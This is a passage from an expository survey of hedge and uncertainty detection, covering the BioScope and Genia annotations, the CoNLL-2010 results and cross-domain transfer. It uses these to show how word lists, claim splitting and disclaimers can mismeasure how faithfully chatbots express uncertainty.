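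Other hedges have no single cue word. Vincze and colleagues give the example "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis". None of the words in "raises the question of" expresses doubt by itself, so the annotators marked the whole phrase as one cue. In another report, a small amount of adenopathy (swollen lymph nodes) "cannot be completely excluded". Because of the word "cannot", a program that looks for negation might record that the patient has no swollen nodes, when the radiologist meant that there may be some.

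A list of hedges can include a phrase like "raises the question of cystitis", but a writer can rephrase it as "makes one wonder about cystitis", which would then have to be added too. Hyland, whose work Kilicoglu and Bergler drew on, also describes hedges that refer to a model, a theory or the limits of an experiment. "In this simulation, the drug reduced inflammation" may be a careful way to avoid saying what the drug does in patients, but it contains only ordinary words.

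### Correcting a count

It might seem that these errors don't matter much if their size is known. Suppose that Light's list flags 200 of the 1,000 sentences in a text. If its precision is 55%, then 110 of the flags are right. If its recall is 79%, those 110 are 79% of all the speculative sentences, so there must be about 139 of them. The true rate is about 14% rather than 20%. In general:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

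The arithmetic is correct, but the result holds only if the list has the same precision and recall on the new text as on the turmeric abstracts. Kilicoglu and Bergler ran the same 14 strings on their two sets of papers and got quite different results. The table below combines their figures with Light's. The flagged rates follow from the published precision, recall and sentence counts, and the last column shows what an evaluator would get by applying the turmeric figures everywhere.

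| Text | Precision | Recall | Flagged by the list | Speculative according to readers | "Corrected" with turmeric figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turmeric abstracts | 0.55 | 0.79 | 9.3% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| *BMC Bioinformatics* papers | 0.65 | 0.52 | 14.0% | 17.5% | 9.7% |
| Fruit-fly papers | 0.79 | 0.40 | 12.5% | 24.7% | 8.7% |

The list flags too many sentences in the turmeric abstracts and too few in the papers, so the correction makes the estimates for the papers worse. In the example above, a flagged rate of 20% would mean a true rate of 25% if the text resembled the *BMC Bioinformatics* papers and 40% if it resembled the fruit-fly papers.

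The annotation rules explain some of this. The labels for both sets of papers follow Medlock and Briscoe's guidelines, which count admissions of ignorance and "whether" questions as hedges, and the list has no strings for either. But because the rules were the same for both sets, they can't explain why the list flags more sentences in the *BMC Bioinformatics* papers when readers found more speculation in the fruit-fly papers.

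A list's precision also changes with how common hedges are. In a text without any hedges, every flag is wrong, so precision is zero however good the list is. The share of definite sentences that the list flags by mistake is more stable, and was about 4.5% in the turmeric abstracts. If that share and the recall stay the same, a flagged rate of 20% implies a true rate of about 21%, not 14%. (The list would find 79% of the hedged sentences, or 16.4% of the text, and wrongly flag another 3.6%.) This method still underestimates the rate for the fruit-fly papers. It gives about 11%, less than half the rate that readers found, because the list's recall was so much lower there.

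Comparisons between chatbots can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two models hedge equally often, but one mostly uses "likely" and the other "might". Counting with Light's list, which includes "likely" but not "might", would find many hedges in the first model's answers and few in the second's. An evaluator can avoid this error by labelling a random sample of each model's answers and measuring the list's precision and recall on each sample.

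### Word lists applied to language models

Researchers still use word lists to score the output of language models, because the lists are easy to apply and anyone can check how they work. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025), groups of two to five models discussed online comments and tried to agree on a short label for the theme of each. The researchers scored each message's confidence by subtracting the number of hedging expressions from the number of certainty expressions and dividing by the message's length. Their lists contained 65 certainty expressions, such as "definitely" and "must", and 70 hedging expressions, such as "might" and "somewhat".

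All of the models became more confident over the rounds by this measure, but that result is hard to interpret. "Must" can express certainty, as in "this must be sarcasm", or duty, as in "society must do better", and many of the comments were about social issues. "Somewhat" usually makes a description vaguer without making it more doubtful. A bare label such as "Misguided Compassion" contains none of the counted words, so it scores zero, the same as a message with one "definitely" and one "perhaps". If a model began with tentative discussion and ended with bare labels, its score would rise even if it had become no more certain.

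DeepSeek hedged the most, but the researchers had left its reasoning text in its messages, and the score may have treated some of that text as hedging. Parfenova and colleagues say the score measures how assertive the language sounds, not how certain the model is.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used a shorter list and applied it more carefully. They gave four models personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and scored the models' explanations of their verdicts. The score was again confident words minus hedges, but per 100 words. The program matched whole words and ignored any that closely followed a negation, so that "not clearly" would not count as confidence.

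They also tested candidate words such as "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", which were common in the explanations and might have looked like signs of caution. The researchers read 200 randomly chosen uses and found that none was a true hedge. About two thirds were direct judgments, such as "Your reaction is reasonable". If they had kept these words, the list would have counted approval as doubt. However, they published no precision or recall for the words they kept, and they acknowledge that the program ignores context. For example, it counts "could" as a hedge in "You could have talked to her first", which is a criticism. The list also leaves out "I think" and "it is possible that", both ordinary ways for a chatbot to express doubt.

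Such gaps matter more when the effects are small. Retelling a dilemma in the third person produced the largest shift, raising the score by 0.082 per 100 words. The explanations averaged about 90 words, so that is one extra confident word, or one fewer hedge, in about every 13 explanations. The change may be real, but a model that reads about "the main person" instead of "I" may also write "could have" less often, and that alone might produce a shift this size.

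The same study gives a reason to doubt that hedge words reveal careful thought. Three of the models it tested write out their reasoning before they answer. Of these, QwQ-32B used the most hedge words in its reasoning, at 3.91 per 100 words. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had another model judge the reasoning, and it found that QwQ-32B seriously re-examined its view in only 14% of cases, compared with 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judging model agreed only moderately with human annotators on this question, but the gap is large.

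### Extraction by a language model

Unlike a word list, a language model can take context into account. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, the researchers split answers into sentences and used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to extract the hedge cue from each one. A second prompt merged cues that were essentially the same. To check the extraction, they annotated 300 samples by hand and found a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.0.

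These figures are far higher than the 0.55 and 0.79 of Light's list, but the two pairs come from very different texts, and the extractor had the easier one. The approach is probably still much better, because an extractor that reads the sentence should handle "in particular" correctly and can recognise phrases that nobody put on a list.

The models that wrote the answers were prompted to express their uncertainty "by precisely hedging" the answer, with no more than one cue per sentence and, if possible, in a single sentence. This would tend to produce answers like "It was probably Vienna", in which the hedge is explicit and easy to find. The check therefore supports using the extractor in that study, where most of the answers came from this prompt. It is much weaker evidence that the extractor works on a long answer to a medical question, which might contain advice, polite disagreement, conditions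 and a disclaimer.

The researchers also discarded any sentence with more than one cue. This probably removed few sentences, because when they dropped the one-cue limit from the prompt for three of the models, the average was still only slightly above one cue per sentence, though the rest of the prompt still told the models to hedge briefly. The rule would be a problem in scientific prose, since it would discard sentences like "Our results suggest that XfK89 might inhibit Felin-9", which has two cues.

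A recall of 1.0 also means less if the sample contained few hedges, and the researchers don't give that number when they report the check. If there were 300 hedges and the extractor found them all, its true recall is very likely at least 99%. If there were only 30, its true recall could be as low as about 90%.

The study defines a cue as a word or phrase that expresses "ambiguity, caution, or indecisiveness", which is broader than doubt about a claim. The check doesn't test whether the cues match the model's confidence, which the researchers estimated separately from 20 more answers to each question.

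## Which part of a sentence a hedge covers

To separate observations from guesses, a program has to find each hedge cue and also its scope, the part of the sentence that the cue makes uncertain. The radiologist who wrote "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis" could see the thickening on the scan and was guessing only about the cystitis.

Vincze and colleagues built BioScope so that researchers could develop and test programs that find scopes. It was the first corpus in which annotators marked both cues and scopes, for speculation and for negation. It has 20,924 sentences in three parts:

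| Part | Documents | Sentences | Hedged sentences | Hedge cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical (radiology) reports | 1,954 | 6,383 | 13.4% | 1,189 |
| Full biology papers | 9 | 2,670 | 19.4% | 714 |
| Biology abstracts | 1,273 | 11,871 | 17.7% | 2,769 |

In all three parts, a hedged sentence contains 1.3 or 1.4 cues on average. A single label on the sentence can't show whether two cues weaken the same statement or different ones.

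### The smallest cue and the widest scope

BioScope's annotators marked the fewest words that express the doubt, then the largest grammatical unit those words could affect. In the examples below, italics mark the cue and parentheses mark its scope, which always includes the cue.

- Mild bladder wall thickening (*raises the question of* cystitis). Here the cue is a whole phrase. In "most likely reflects airways disease", by contrast, it is only "likely", which needs no help from "most".
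- Slightly increased perihilar lung markings (*may* (*indicate* early reactive airways disease)). Here "may" and "indicate" each express doubt without the other, so each has its own scope, one inside the other. The lung markings are outside both, since the radiologist saw them.
- (A small amount of adenopathy *cannot be* completely *excluded*). A verb's scope normally starts at the verb and runs to the end of the clause. But this sentence is passive, and in the active version, "We cannot exclude a small amount of adenopathy", the swollen nodes would come after the verb. The annotators therefore included the subject.
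- It (*seems* that the treatment is successful). (The treatment *seems* to be successful). These two sentences make the same claim, but in the second "the treatment" has moved in front of the verb. The annotators extended the scope to the left so that it covers the same content in both.

Grammar doesn't always show which words a hedge covers. "Mild viral or reactive airways disease is detected" has two readings. The disease may be definitely mild and only its type uncertain, or it may be either mild and viral or reactive and not mild. The annotators usually couldn't tell from context which was meant, so they chose the wider scope, which includes "mild". A program that treats everything in the scope as uncertain will record doubt about the severity, even if the radiologist had none.

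Scopes also had to be unbroken stretches of text. In "Atelectasis in the right mid zone is, however, possible", the scope runs from "Atelectasis" (a partial collapse of the lung) to "possible", so it includes "however", even though that word can't be uncertain.

Vincze explains that the annotators preferred wide scopes to avoid losing potentially important information. This makes sense for a database of facts, where a missing entry usually does less harm than a false one. Wide scopes are a worse choice for measuring honesty, because a scope that is too wide credits the speaker with doubts they never expressed.

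### Spans of text and biological events

The Genia Event corpus labels every biological event in a sentence separately, with "certain" as the default, and marks no spans. One event can be part of another. If a protein inactivates an inhibitor of NF-kappa B, for example, Genia has one event for the inactivation and another for the inhibition. BioScope's annotators would see a single verb with its subject and object.

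The difference matters when a hedge comes before a long clause. In one abstract, the data "suggest" that changes in the protein complex AP-1 are a key mechanism for increasing the transcription of IL-2, and that these changes "may underlie" costimulation. Genia's annotators found six events in this sentence. They labelled two as probable, being a key mechanism and underlying costimulation, and left the other four as certain: the changes, the increase, the transcription and the costimulation. In BioScope, the scope of "suggest" runs to the end of the sentence and covers all six.

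In 2011, Vincze and colleagues compared the BioScope and Genia corpora on 958 abstracts that appear in both. They counted 5,236 events that were within a speculative scope in BioScope, labeled "probable" in Genia, or both. Only 1,295 of them, about 25%, met both conditions. Another 3,761 met only the BioScope condition, and 180 met only the Genia condition.

The published agreement rate for speculation and negation together is 48%. This is close to the F1 score of one corpus against the other, which comes to 49%. It can't be the share of marked events on which the corpora agree, because that share is 32% based on the counts.

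BioScope's scopes contain 88% of the events that Genia's annotators labeled probable (recall), but only 26% of the events inside those scopes have that label (precision).

To find out why the labels differed, Vincze and colleagues read 200 sentences with mismatches, half of them about negation. Where only BioScope had a mark, 68% of the mismatches came from events inside other events, as in the AP-1 sentence. Another 20% came from different views of what words mean, 7% from grammar and 5% from annotation errors. Where only Genia had a mark, 72% came from differences over meaning. For instance, Genia's annotators labelled "inducible" activity as probable because the word means only that something can induce it, whereas BioScope's annotators did not count ability as speculation.

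The comparison left out events that Genia's annotators labelled doubtful, such as those a study set out to investigate. Only 17% of the doubtful events were in a speculative scope, so including them would have lowered the agreement further.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Scope-based and Event-based Negation/Speculation Annotations* (2012), Stenetorp, Pyysalo and colleagues tried to convert scopes into event labels. Their simplest rule marked an event as speculative if the word expressing it was inside a speculative scope. The rule had 18% precision and 34% recall on test data from a 2011 competition based on Genia.

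They then added an exception for any event that is part of another event in the same scope. If a paper raises the possibility that "FimR modulates mfa1 expression", the modulation is in doubt but the expression of mfa1 is not. The exception raised precision to 29% and lowered recall by only one point. Some of the remaining errors came from mistakes in the scopes, which a program had marked. A classifier that also used the surrounding words reached 54% precision and 32% recall.

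The same problem arises with chatbot answers. In "The antibiotic probably caused the rash you noticed on Tuesday", "probably" applies to the cause, not to the rash or the day. An evaluator who splits this sentence into claims and marks them all as hedged will record more doubt than the answer expresses. Labels on individual claims, like Genia's labels on events, avoid this.

### One hedge in an answer with three claims

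Long answers make the problem worse, because a label on the whole answer covers even more text than a BioScope scope. Suppose a chatbot answers: "Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. It can cause a rash. Your rash is probably a reaction to it." The model assigns near certainty to the first two claims and a probability of about 70% to the claim that the drug caused this rash. The table compares this answer with two altered versions. One drops "probably" and adds "I'm an AI and can make mistakes" at the end. The other moves "probably" to the claim about penicillin.

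| | How sure the model is | Original answer | General disclaimer | Misplaced hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin | nearly certain | plain | plain | "probably" |
| It can cause a rash | nearly certain | plain | plain | plain |
| The rash is a reaction to it | about 70% | "probably" | plain | plain |
| Label for the whole answer | | hedged | hedged | hedged |

An evaluator who checks only whether an answer contains a hedge, and counts disclaimers as hedges, gives all three versions the same label. But only the original shows the user which claim to check. The version with the misplaced hedge is the worst because it casts doubt on a textbook fact and presents the guess as certain.

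The disclaimer's scope is unclear. Scopes in BioScope never extend beyond a sentence, so under its rules the disclaimer covers none of the three claims. A reader might instead apply it to all three, which would cast as much doubt on whether amoxicillin is a penicillin as on what caused the rash. Either way, the user can't tell that the third claim is the weak one.

Even an accurate disclaimer, such as "about one in ten of my claims is wrong", would have this problem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness for each assertion separately.

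### What disclaimers respond to

If disclaimers expressed doubt about particular claims, they should depend mainly on those claims. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) is a study of 35,055 answers in which 41 models recommended mental health interventions. Of these answers, 85% advised consulting a professional and 11% said that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations. For the same cases, 95% of answers advised seeing a professional when a patient or caregiver seemed to be asking, compared with 66% when the person asking seemed to be a clinician. This difference is reasonable because clinicians need the advice less, but it shows that the advice depends partly on who is asking.

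The statement that the model is not qualified was much more common in some models' answers than in others. Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91% of its answers, and 21 other models included it in fewer than 2%. Its developer may have trained Qwen 3.5 Plus to add a standard sentence, so the high rate doesn't necessarily mean that it was less confident in its answers. The rate also varied somewhat by subject and was highest for medication, at 21%.

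*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) counts "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as a disclaimer but not "I suggest you consult your physician", which doesn't explicitly mention the model's limits. The researchers recorded only whether each answer contained a disclaimer, so their data can't show which claims in an answer were doubtful.

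A disclaimer can also accompany a false claim without correcting it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023) examined 100 answers per model that supported a false health claim. Generic advice to consult medical professionals appeared in 25% of ChatGPT's answers, 28% of GPT-4's and 32% of Bing Copilot's. Many answers also qualified the false claim itself, often by mentioning that studies were "still in their early stages". An evaluator should credit that qualification, because the reader learns from it what is uncertain and why. These models are old, but the distinction between generic advice and a qualified claim applies to newer ones too.

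Readers may not treat a general disclaimer as a warning. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated their trust in AI-generated information above the midpoint of the scale even when it came with disclaimers. One participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Participants who saw a banner at the top rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.11 on average, but those who saw no disclaimer rated it at 3.12. This suggests that people can't report the influence very accurately, so the ratings are weak evidence. But if some readers do take a disclaimer as a sign of reliability, an evaluator who counts it as a hedge is assuming that it lowers their confidence when it raises it.

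### How evaluators split answers into claims

Researchers who check long answers for factual errors already work claim by claim. A language model rewrites the answer as a list of short statements, and then a model compares each one with a source such as Wikipedia. In *VERISCORE* (2024), the model that extracts the claims reads one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace pronouns with what they refer to, such as "it" with "amoxicillin". The model skips advice and opinions, which have no source to check against.

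These methods were mostly designed to find false statements, and their designers disagree about what to do with hedges. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs the model to leave hedges out when it extracts claims, so "XfK89 might inhibit Felin-9" would become "XfK89 inhibits Felin-9". The next step checks whether the retrieved documents support this claim. If the documents also say "might", they don't support the version without the hedge, and the evaluation counts the claim as unsupported. A chatbot that correctly reported its source's uncertainty would be penalised for an overstatement that the extraction step introduced.

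*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) similarly instructs a model to extract the factual association from wording such as "may be" or "could be", provided that documentation, reputable user reports or community consensus back it. The researchers used this instruction in both training and evaluation. If training removes "may be" before checking a claim, the model being trained has little reason to say "may be" when it is unsure.

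The same prompt includes an instruction to split sentences that join different facts with "and" or "or". This works for "and", but splitting at "or" could turn the radiologist's "viral or reactive airways disease" from one uncertain diagnosis into two definite ones.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) take more care in *TriQua*. They tell the extracting model to keep words such as "can" and "may" in the claim, and one worked example keeps "potentially" in a statement that a chemical is potentially carcinogenic. But they also tell it to exclude speculation, predictions and remarks beginning "As an AI". In another example, a writer says that a city plan "will likely destroy local businesses", and the correct output is an empty list. A hedged claim can therefore be extracted with its hedge or left out, depending on whether the extracting model reads it as fact or speculation. The prompt also excludes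 an AI's statements about what it could not find, which removes some of its most direct admissions of ignorance.

One way to test a splitter is to check for entailment, which *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) defines as every extracted claim having to be true if the original text is true. "XfK89 might inhibit Felin-9" can be true when "XfK89 inhibits Felin-9" is false, so a splitter that drops "might" fails the test. Liu and colleagues had two language models apply such a test to three splitters and explicitly told them to fail any claim that had lost a "might", "could" or "probably". On long answers about varied subjects, the more lenient judge passed 98.5% of TriQua's claims, 97.0% of VeriScore's and 92.9% of RefChecker's. RefChecker reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object.

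These rates are high, but they cover all claims, and most claims may have had no hedge to lose. TriQua extracted 10,032 claims, so about 146 failed. If only a few hundred claims came from hedged sentences, the failures could include a large share of them. The test also can't detect a hedged claim that the splitter left out, since it examines only extracted claims.

A manual check in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) has a similar limit. Two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found only one that misstated the original answer, plus 13 that were correct but needed surrounding context to make sense. But the answers were biographies and texts on science and geography, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *LoGU* (2024) that long answers typically contain few explicit expressions of uncertainty.

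Splitting can also change what a claim is about while leaving the hedge intact. *MedScore* (2025) gives the example of a sentence stating that people "who are told they have low fertility" may still be able to conceive. The extracted claim is only that "individuals may still be able to conceive". It keeps the "may" but drops the condition, which leaves it with almost no information. An evaluator who only compared hedge cues before and after splitting would miss this error.

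Yang and colleagues designed their LoGU evaluation around hedges instead, sorting the claims in a biography into supported, refuted and uncertain. They also require the uncertainty to be specific. "I do not know her birthday" counts, but "I am not sure about her early life" is too broad, because it could cover her birthplace, schooling, parents or all of them. They exclude overly broad statements when they score how accurately a model expresses uncertainty, and report that models without their training tended to hedge this broadly.

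In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) decide in advance which facts an answer should cover. For example, they ask a model to describe a film, including its director, running time and awards, and then label each item correct, incorrect or uncertain. This makes it much easier to tell what a hedge covers and lets them compare models on the same items. However, the labels record only whether the model expressed uncertainty about an item, not how much, so "probably" and "I have no idea" count the same. The method also works only for questions whose parts the evaluator can list beforehand.

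This difficulty rarely arises with short questions. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) define their measure over all the assertions in an answer, but they didn't split answers into assertions when preparing their training data because at least 98% of the answers contained only one. In "It was probably Woody Allen", for example, the hedge can apply to only one claim. Good results on such questions show that a model can choose a suitable hedge, but not that it can put the hedge on the right claim in a longer answer. Eikema and colleagues say that extending their method to long answers will require carefully tuning how those answers are divided into claims.

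## The CoNLL-2010 competition and performance on new kinds of text

In 2010, 23 research teams tested their hedge detectors on the same texts in the annual competition of the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL). Farkas and colleagues set three tasks: finding uncertain sentences in biology papers (22 teams), finding them in Wikipedia paragraphs (16 teams), and marking each hedge cue and its exact scope in the biology papers (13 teams).

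For the biology tasks, the teams developed their programs on 14,541 labelled sentences from BioScope. The test set had 5,003 sentences from 15 other papers on similar subjects, such as fruit flies and human blood cells. The Wikipedia task had 11,111 sentences for training and 9,634 for testing.

The competition had three tracks. In the closed track, a program could learn about uncertainty only from the data for its own kind of text. The cross-domain track also allowed the labels for the other kind of text, so a program for Wikipedia could learn from the biology papers. The open track allowed any other resource, such as a list of hedge words the team wrote by hand.

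### The results

The table shows the winning entry's score for each task, from 0 to 100. Teams in the sentence tasks could also submit the exact cues they found, which the organisers scored separately.

| What the program had to find | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 for flagging every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain sentences, biology | 85.0 | 87.7 | 86.4 | 27.3 |
| Uncertain sentences, Wikipedia | 72.0 | 51.7 | 60.2 | 37.6 |
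| Exact cues, biology | 81.7 | 81.0 | 81.3 | |
| Exact cues, Wikipedia | 63.0 | 25.7 | 36.5 | |
| Exact cues with exact scopes, biology | 59.6 | 55.2 | 57.3 | |

The last column is calculated from the share of uncertain sentences in each test set, which was 790 of 5,003 for biology and 2,234 of 9,634 for Wikipedia. A program that flags every sentence has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to that share, p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). On a 100-point scale, that is 27.3 for biology (p = 0.158) and 37.6 for Wikipedia (p = 0.232). The best biology program beat this baseline by 59 points, and the best Wikipedia program beat it by 23.

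All 17 programs entered in the Wikipedia task had higher precision than recall. Farkas and colleagues suggest that the teams may have relied only on patterns they trusted, or that the training text lacked many of the expressions in the test set. The most extreme program was right about 94.2% of the sentences it flagged but found only 6.6% of the uncertain ones. Its F1 of 12.3 is far below the score for flagging every sentence, but a Wikipedia editor looking for a few sentences to fix would surely prefer it.

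Low recall also distorts counts of uncertain sentences. Annotators marked 23.2% of the sentences in the Wikipedia test set as uncertain, and 15.8% in the biology test set. The winning Wikipedia program, by Maria Georgescul, flagged about 16.7%, and the winning biology program, by Buzhou Tang's team, flagged about 16.3%. Judging by the programs' counts alone, the two test sets would seem about equally uncertain.

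### How the choice of sentences affects F1

Wikipedia's editors can tag a passage that contains weasel words, which hide who holds a claim or on what evidence. Farkas and colleagues began with 5,874 tagged paragraphs from past versions of articles. They labelled a random sample of 438 and listed the most frequent cue phrases. They then collected two more sets of paragraphs, one with those phrases and one without. They wanted many examples of weasel words, but also many harmless uses of the same words.

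That is a sensible way to collect training material, but it also means that the organisers' choices largely determined the base rate, the share of sentences that are uncertain. The base rate affects every program's F1.

Tang's program found 87.7% of the uncertain biology sentences and wrongly flagged about 2.9% of the others. At the same error rates, its F1 would rise from 86 to 92 on a text where half of the sentences were uncertain, and fall to 72 on one where only 5% were. Almost four in ten of its flags would be wrong in the 5% case.

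The same thing can happen with chatbots. If an evaluator tests a detector on answers to very hard questions, and models hedge half of the sentences in those answers, the detector will look better than on everyday answers with few hedges. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate of hedged sentences.

### Labelling words or classifying sentences

The three best entries for biology sentences used sequence labelling, which labels each word as beginning a cue, continuing a cue or being outside any cue. A sequence labeller chooses the most likely series of labels for the whole sentence, so each word's label depends on those of its neighbours. If the program finds at least one cue, it flags the sentence.

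Georgescul's Wikipedia program used a bag-of-words method, which treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The method classifies the sentence as a whole and doesn't have to locate the cue.

Farkas and colleagues think the difference comes from the cues. Biologists hedge in relatively simple patterns, and the nearby words usually show whether a word like "appear" expresses doubt. Weasel phrases are more varied. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, found that the cues marked in the Wikipedia data include "some of schumann's best choral writing". A program is unlikely to see that phrase again, so it can't rely on memorising it.

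According to Szarvas and colleagues, sequence labellers do especially badly here because they often mark nothing when the start and end of a cue are hard to determine, and so they miss the sentence. A bag-of-words program can flag the sentence about Schumann because it contains "some" and "best", without deciding whether "choral writing" is part of the cue.

Szarvas and colleagues also ran three programs of their own on the competition's data:

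| Program | Biology sentences | Wikipedia sentences | Exact Wikipedia cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence labeller | 87.0 | 47.0 | 32.7 |
| Classifier that judges each word separately | 85.8 | 58.1 | 22.3 |
| Dictionary | 81.4 | 58.6 | 19.5 |

The dictionary flagged any word or two-word phrase that had been a cue in more than half of its uses in the training text. On Wikipedia sentences it beat the two more sophisticated programs and came within two points of Georgescul's winning score, but it was the worst of the three at locating the exact cues. An evaluator who wants to know how strongly a chatbot hedged needs to know which cue it used, so a high sentence score is not enough.

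### Why the organisers questioned their own scope measure

In the scope task, a program got credit only if it marked the cue and the start and end of its scope exactly right. A near miss lowered both precision and recall because it counted as both a false positive and a false negative.

Farkas and colleagues called both requirements questionable. People usually care more about which part of the text is uncertain than which word the program picked as the cue, and it matters little whether a scope includes a comma or a bracketed citation. The organisers kept the strict rule because it was unambiguous, while researchers could disagree about which differences to ignore, especially across subjects.

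The rule also treats harmless and serious errors alike. In the radiologist's sentence about bladder wall thickening, for example, only the cystitis is in doubt. A program that included the full stop in the scope would get no credit, and neither would one that included the thickening, although only the second error would mark an observation as a guess.

Apostolova, Tomuro and Demner-Fushman (2011), in *Automatic Extraction of Lexico-Syntactic Patterns for Detection of Negation and Speculation Scopes*, scored the same program on BioScope both by an F1 that counts the individual words inside scopes and by the percentage of scopes it got exactly right.

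| Text | F1 on words | Scopes exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 75.6 | 71.4% |
| Biology abstracts | 73.9 | 65.3% |
| Full biology papers | 79.0 | 52.6% |

The program did best on full papers by the first measure and worst by the second, and neither number is a good summary. The program caught 98% of the uncertain words in the papers, but about a third of the words it marked as uncertain were not. Counting words gives the program partial credit even when the scope it marks is much too wide.

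Finding a hedge is also a different skill from finding its scope. Roser Morante's team wrote the program that won the scope task. It scored 4 points lower than the program by Huiwei Zhou's team at finding exact cues, but 13 points higher when the scopes also had to be right.

Exact matching causes similar trouble in tests of language models. If a human annotator marks "likely" as the cue and the extractor returns "it is likely that", a strict comparison counts an error, even though both found the same hedge. A more useful test would check whether they agree on which claim is hedged and how strongly.

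### Two related competitions

A 2009 competition used events, as in the Genia corpus, instead of scopes. *Overview of BioNLP’09 Shared Task on Event Extraction* (Kim, Ohta and colleagues, 2009) reports that 24 teams tried to find biological events in abstracts. Six of them also tried to identify which events the text denied or only speculated about. The best program for speculation had a precision of 50.7 and a recall of 16.8, for an F1 of 25.3.

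The organisers blamed the labels, which recorded that an event was speculative but didn't mark the words that made it so. Another likely reason is that a program had to find an event before it could label it speculative, and this one found only about 35% of all events. Missed events can't be the whole explanation, because when Stenetorp and colleagues gave their classifier the correct events, its recall was still only 32%.

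In the 2010 i2b2 competition, programs received medical problems mentioned in hospital notes and had to decide whether each was present, absent, possible, hypothetical, conditional or somebody else's. *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Riloff and Meystre, 2011) reports that the best program had an overall F1 of 93.6 but scored only 64.3 on "possible".

The overall score barely reflects this weakness because only 4.8% of the problems in the test set were "possible". A program that never used that label but got everything else right would score 95.2. After the competition, Kim, Riloff and Meystre improved their program to 94.2 overall, which beat the winner, but its score on "possible" was 64.2, no better than the winner's.

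An evaluator who sorts a chatbot's claims into "confident", "hedged" and "refused" could run into the same problem. If most claims are confident, a detector can have high overall accuracy and still be bad at recognising hedges. The evaluator should report a separate score for each label.

The hospital notes also had an unusual hedge cue, a question mark in front of many of the "possible" problems. For example, "?pneumonia" would mean that the patient might have pneumonia. A program that learned this rule could rarely apply it to a chatbot's answers, where a question mark usually ends a question.

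### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

Szarvas and colleagues report that only three teams in the CoNLL competition improved their results by using the other kind of text. The different definitions of uncertainty probably contributed, since a biology program trained on the Wikipedia labels would also learn to flag "legendary".

Szarvas and colleagues removed this obstacle by relabelling the biology, Wikipedia and news texts under one scheme that excludes weasel words. They then trained their sequence labeller on the same kind of text as the test set, on another kind, or on both. The table gives the F1 for uncertain sentences in six of their ten comparisons.

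| Text tested | Other text | Same kind only | Other kind only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | biology papers and abstracts | 87.4 | 74.2 | 87.6 |
| Biology papers | Wikipedia | 84.4 | 75.1 | 85.9 |
| News | biology papers and abstracts | 77.1 | 70.5 | 79.5 |
| News | Wikipedia | 77.1 | 74.8 | 81.2 |
| Fruit-fly papers | abstracts on blood cells | 85.1 | 79.1 | 88.2 |
| Blood-cell papers | abstracts on blood cells | 80.2 | 82.9 | 88.6 |
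| Average of all ten comparisons | | 80.6 | 77.4 | 84.0 |

The score of 87.4 on Wikipedia is much higher than the 60.2 that won the competition. The program had more training text, but the score is probably higher mainly because the program no longer had to find weasel words. Wikipedia's ordinary hedges seem to be about as easy to detect as those in biology texts.

A program trained only on biology text lost 13 points on Wikipedia. One trained on Wikipedia lost only 2 points on news, which uses similar language. On the blood-cell papers, the program did better when trained on abstracts about the same subject than when trained on the papers themselves, because the abstracts had about eight times as many sentences.

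The losses depended heavily on the type of uncertainty. When the program was trained on biology text and tested on Wikipedia, its F1 for epistemic cues, such as "may", was 75.9, compared with 83.4 for one trained on Wikipedia. For doxastic cues, which report what someone believes, the scores were 48.8 and 89.2. Wikipedia editors often write that people "believe" or "allege" something, while biologists rarely do.

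This is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants to detect a chatbot's own doubt, but the pattern doesn't always hold. In *Uncertainty Detection in Hungarian Texts*, Vincze (2014) trained a program on Hungarian Wikipedia and tested it on crime news. Its F1 for epistemic cues was 25.1, compared with 46.5 for a program trained on the news.

In the other direction, Vincze trained a program on news and used it to find cues of all types in Wikipedia. Its precision was 60.0, almost the same as the 59.7 of a program trained on Wikipedia, but its recall was only 18.0, compared with 37.5. Someone who checked only the flagged cues would have found the usual share of mistakes and might not have noticed that the program was finding only about half as many cues.

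Szarvas and colleagues estimate that a detector can reach an F1 of 60 to 70 for cues on a new kind of text without any new labels, and 70 to 80 with about 3,000 newly labelled sentences. It can reach the same 70 to 80 with only 1,000 if it also learns from the older labels in the right way.

Their method gives the program two weights for each clue, one that all texts share and one for the new text alone. In biology, for example, "or" is a common hedge cue, so its shared weight may point towards uncertainty. If "or" is rarely a hedge in the new text, the second weight can cancel the first. For clues that work the same way everywhere, such as "may", the program can rely mostly on the shared weight.

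### Later neural networks

Scores on the competition's Wikipedia sentences rose slowly after 2010. In *Exploring Different Dimensions of Attention for Uncertainty Detection*, Adel and Schütze (2016) built a neural network that compared each word with known cue phrases to decide how much weight to give it. Its best F1 on Wikipedia was 67.5. A close variant scored 85.6 on biology, slightly below Tang's 2010 result.

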